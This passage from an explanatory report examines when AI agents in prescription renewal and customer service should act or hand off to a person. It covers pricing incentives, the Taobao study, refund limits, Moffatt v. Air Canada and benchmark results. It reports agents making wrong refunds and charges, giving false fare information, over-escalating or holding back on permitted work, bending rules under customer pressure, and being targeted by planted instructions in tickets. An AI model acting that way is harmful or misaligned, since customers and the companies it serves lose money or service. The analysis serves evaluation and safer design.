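The memorandum also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician. If the cap held up in court, and an escalation cost the company $39 while a wrong renewal cost it at most $200, R would be about 5. The company's cheapest policy would then be to act whenever the AI was more than about 80% sure. Counting the patient's losses could justify a much higher threshold.

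The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue, so the company's incentive is probably better than this calculation implies. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Until patients can recover their losses in practice, the state shouldn't rely on the company's own costs to lead it to a safe threshold.

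### Agreement between physicians as a yardstick

According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This comparison is a reasonable starting point because physicians have no set of correct answers for renewals. If two of them often disagree about the same patient, nobody can expect the AI to match both.

But the AI could agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be less safe, because a simple percentage counts all disagreements equally. Two physicians might differ mainly over whether to see a patient sooner, while the AI and a physician might differ over whether a drug is dangerous. Agreement can also be high by chance. In the five-month data, the AI and the physicians would have agreed on about 61% of cases if each had kept the same overall mix of decisions but assigned them to cases at random, so the actual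 85% is less impressive than it looks.

A bigger problem is that the AI and the reviewer may be missing the same information. If the reviewer sees only what the AI collected, both may approve a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out, and their agreement would count as a success. Comparing several physicians' decisions wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because none of them would have the test result.

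Outside evaluation could fix some of these problems. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are now reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state. Those clinicians would learn most by deciding a sample of cases with the full health record and without seeing the AI's answer. The state could also add invented patients with known dangers, such as a new ulcer in someone who takes a blood thinner, and count how many of their prescriptions the AI tries to renew.

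## Customer service, refunds and payments

Utah's officials welcomed unnecessary escalations while physicians were reviewing every case anyway. Customer-service departments usually count every escalation as a failure, because they bought the agent to keep conversations away from their staff. The handoff rate is the share of conversations that the agent passes to a person, and the containment rate is the share that end without reaching a person. The resolution rate is meant to be the share in which the agent solved the customer's problem, but a company can rarely observe that, so it guesses from what the customer does next.

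| What happened (invented figures) | Conversations | Contained | Resolved, if silence after an answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent answered, and the customer gave up | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent asked a question, and the customer left | 50 | Yes | No |
| The agent passed the customer to a person | 300 | No | No |

Containment is 70% and the reported resolution rate is 65%, but the agent solved only 50% of the problems. Suppose the company hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have reached one get an unhelpful answer and give up. Containment rises to 80% and reported resolution to 75%, although the agent still solves only 50% of the problems.

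### Charging for each resolution

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. If a customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution.

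Intercom doesn't charge for some failures. It charges nothing if the customer leaves after a clarifying question, and it deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. As written, the deduction rule doesn't cover someone who starts a new conversation or phones. A conversation can count as resolved even if the customer has asked for a person, provided the company has set Fin to collect information first and the customer then stops replying. This is hard to defend, especially as Intercom doesn't charge for a phone call if the caller hangs up during a transfer.

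| How the conversation ends | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer leaves after an answer, satisfied or not | $0.99 |
| Fin completes a procedure that the company set up to end with a person | $0.99 |
| Fin escalates because the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated | None |
| Fin escalates under a rule that covers the company's whole account | None |

Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing software, says this pricing aligns with the value users receive. A vendor that earns nothing from a failed answer does have a reason to improve its answers, but it also gets paid when a customer believes a wrong answer or gives up. On any single conversation, Intercom earns at least as much when Fin attempts an answer as when it escalates by default, however likely the answer is to be wrong. If a wrong answer costs the client $100 and a handoff costs $5, the client would want Fin to answer only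 when it was at least 95% sure.

This incentive isn't evidence that Intercom suppresses escalations. Clients write their own escalation rules and can switch vendors, and Fin escalates by default when it detects frustration. Intercom also charges for planned handoffs, so its revenue depends less on avoiding them. But clients pay $0.99 for a handoff written into a procedure and nothing for one written as an account-wide rule, which gives them an odd incentive to use account-wide rules. Under a fairer contract, clients would pay the same for a correct handoff as for a resolution, and nothing if the customer made contact again about the same problem, by any route, within a week.

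### When the handoff comes too late

Alibaba already measures repeat contact. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised experiment on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Across 680,676 chats, most of them handled by people, 43% of customers contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days. A customer going quiet at the end of a chat is therefore weak evidence that the problem was solved.

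An AI agent handled 11,069 of the simpler chats while human workers supervised. The researchers compared these with similar chats that people handled alone.

| How the agent's chat ended | Share | Length | Repeat contact | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software found the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
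| The supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

A containment rate would count only the first row as a success, yet those customers gave much lower ratings than customers served by people from the start. Customers whom the agent passed on for technical reasons were about as satisfied as those served only by people. The worst results came when the agent escalated because the customer was frustrated, which usually happened late in the chat. The workers who took over those chats also wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. A containment target could make this worse by leading the agent to keep trying until the customer is angry.

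Some of those customers might have been angry with a human worker too, and matching similar chats can't fully correct for that. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and the agent is now two years old. The study sorts escalations by cause, not by whether the agent could have handled the case, so it doesn't show how many were unnecessary.

### Four requests to one agent

A support agent needs different tolerances for different requests. In this invented example, a handoff costs $5, as it does for the invoice agent, and the threshold rule sets how confident the agent must be to act.

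| Request | Cost of a mistake | Threshold | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | $10 for a wasted trip | 50% | Answers from the company's current list |
| A $50 refund, within its limit | $50 | 90% | Checks the order and pays |
| A stolen card | Possibly thousands of dollars | None | Blocks the card, then brings in a person |
| A legal complaint | Unknown | None | Acknowledges it and passes it on |

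The last two requests both need a person, but the agent should block the card first. A thief can spend money while the customer waits in a queue, and the bank can easily unblock the card later. The agent should leave the legal complaint to the person, because it can usually wait a few hours and a careless reply might admit liability.

### Choosing the route before writing the reply

In a 2026 article for freeCodeCamp, a software engineer describes a triage agent built in 24 hours for a programming contest. It handled support tickets for HackerRank (which runs coding tests), Claude and Visa. The engineer thought two of the three domains could tolerate a wrong answer but the third, presumably Visa, could not.

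The agent chooses a route before it drafts any text. A first step labels the ticket's subject and flags risks such as a stolen card. An ordinary Python function, not a language model, then sends the ticket to a person, politely declines it or allows a model to draft an answer. The function also sends the ticket to a person if a search of the support documents finds nothing relevant enough. The engineer chose this order on the grounds that a model that both chooses the route and writes the answer tends to conclude that it has an answer. Declining off-topic tickets, such as questions about the weather, prevents unnecessary escalations.

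This is a good design, but the function is only as reliable as the labels it receives. A language model appears to assign those labels, so a ticket that misleads the model can still take the wrong route. The engineer also admits that the agent's pattern-matching defences against planted instructions worked only in English, although one ticket contained some in French.

Other models then check some drafts against the documents. The engineer set a pass mark of 0.7 for risky tickets and 0.5 for ordinary ones, but in the published code the stricter mark never applies, because every ticket with a risk flag goes to a person before drafting. Those flags also cover appeals against test scores and requests to delete data, which are more likely to concern HackerRank and Claude than Visa, so tolerance for error depends more on the request than on the domain.

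The agent escalated too much when a ticket contained several requests. If one request was risky, it sent the whole ticket to a person, even if the ticket also contained four simple questions. The engineer recommends splitting such tickets, answering the safe parts and escalating the rest. The article gives no separate rates for unnecessary escalations and wrong answers. The engineer tuned every threshold on ten labelled tickets and calls this the project's main weakness. Even ten correct decisions out of ten would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

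### Limits on refunds

A company can let an agent refund up to $50 without approval, but a limit per refund doesn't limit the total. If the agent makes 200 wrong refunds of $50, the company loses $10,000 even though each refund is within the limit. This could easily happen, because every conversation uses the same agent and customers share tricks that work.

Suppose the agent normally refunds $1,200 a day. A daily limit of $2,000 would let it handle most busy days, with any refunds beyond that going to a person. The company could lose at most $2,000 a day to bad refunds. The limit will cause unnecessary escalations when, say, a warehouse fault produces hundreds of genuine claims, but a manager should know what the agent is paying out on such a day anyway. A separate limit for each customer would stop one person from claiming $50 ten times. The invoice agent needs similar totals for each supplier,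 since a fraudster who knows the limit for a single bill can send twenty bills just below it.

The payment system should enforce these limits, because customers may be able to persuade an agent to ignore an instruction in its prompt. Rabanser and colleagues include a check for agents that bend the rules after emotional appeals, false claims of authority or threats to complain.

Limits on amounts don't catch every wrong payment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes one agent in simulated airline bookings that refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100, and another that charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. A general $200 limit would have allowed the refund, and no limit on the amount can identify the right payment method. The agent also has to check the rule that applies and get the customer's agreement. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test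 of voice agents, marks an irreversible action as a violation if the agent skips a required disclosure or acts without a clear sign that the customer wants it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can also cost a company money by giving wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy excluded requests made after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

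In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt, a customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

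Business Law Today points out that a tribunal, not a court, decided the case. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't submit the relevant part, so the tribunal didn't decide whether clear terms could have protected it. The case also concerned a statement rather than an action, so it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent cancels the wrong booking or pays the wrong person.

Even so, the case shows why not every question should be treated as low-risk. A wrong answer about bereavement fares cost the airline more than 100 times the $5 assumed here for a handoff, though the question looks as harmless as one about opening hours.

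### Figures that separate the two errors

Few published figures separate unnecessary escalations from wrong autonomous actions in customer service. τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, grade each simulated conversation as a pass or a fail, so a needless handoff and a wrong refund can lower the score equally. Their consistency measure, pass^k, has the same problem.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) breaks down failures across three models and four kinds of service. In 70.3% of failures, the agent never took a required action, and in 20.4% it took an action with wrong details, such as the wrong item. Some failures of the first kind were premature transfers to a person, but the breakdown doesn't give their share.

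*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring both errors. It tested 14 recent models on 132 customer-service cases, with another model playing customers of different temperaments. After correctly approving a request, the agent still transferred a neutral customer to a manager in 3.8% of conversations. The rate rose to 31.2% when the customer asked why the problem had occurred. In one such case, the agent's records already contained the answer, but 17 of the 20 models in the wider study still called in a manager.

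Other cases required the agent to refuse a request, take a phone number and notify a manager. With neutral customers, 0.7% of these conversations failed because of how they ended. When the customer said "never mind" after the refusal, 25% failed this way, mostly because the agent let the customer go without escalating. Intercom's definition would probably count many of those conversations as resolved, since the customer received an answer and left without asking for more. The customers were simulated. Each model had only one conversation per case with each temperament, so the results for all 14 models together are more reliable than those for any one model.

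Whether an escalation is unnecessary also depends on the company's policy. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an agent correctly refuses to refund a completed flight, but transfers the customer to a person when they demand a supervisor. That is a mistake under a τ²-bench policy that allows transfers only for requests the agent can't handle. Fin would escalate by default, because the customer asked for a person. Companies also need to define what counts as a handoff. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a live transfer or a promise that a person will contact the customer, but not just providing a phone number.

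*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an agent's consequential actions are correct, separately from how often it completes the task. The paper compares three versions of an agent, all using GPT-5.1, on τ²-bench's retail cases.

| Version | Consequential actions that were wrong | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 13.4% | 60.8% |
| Agent that holds back when unsure | 3.5% | 25.4% |
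| Agent with a record of the task and a separate check before each consequential action | 8.5% | 69.3% |

The most cautious version prevented most wrong actions but left three quarters of the tasks unfinished. The version with a separate check made fewer wrong actions than the ordinary agent and completed more tasks. A company that can send unfinished cases to staff might still prefer the most cautious version if wrong actions are expensive enough. But an unfinished task may not be an unnecessary escalation, since the agent may have refused the request or made a mistake.

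Like τ-bench, τ²-bench contains some faulty tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one in which a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed the task because the expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled bookings.
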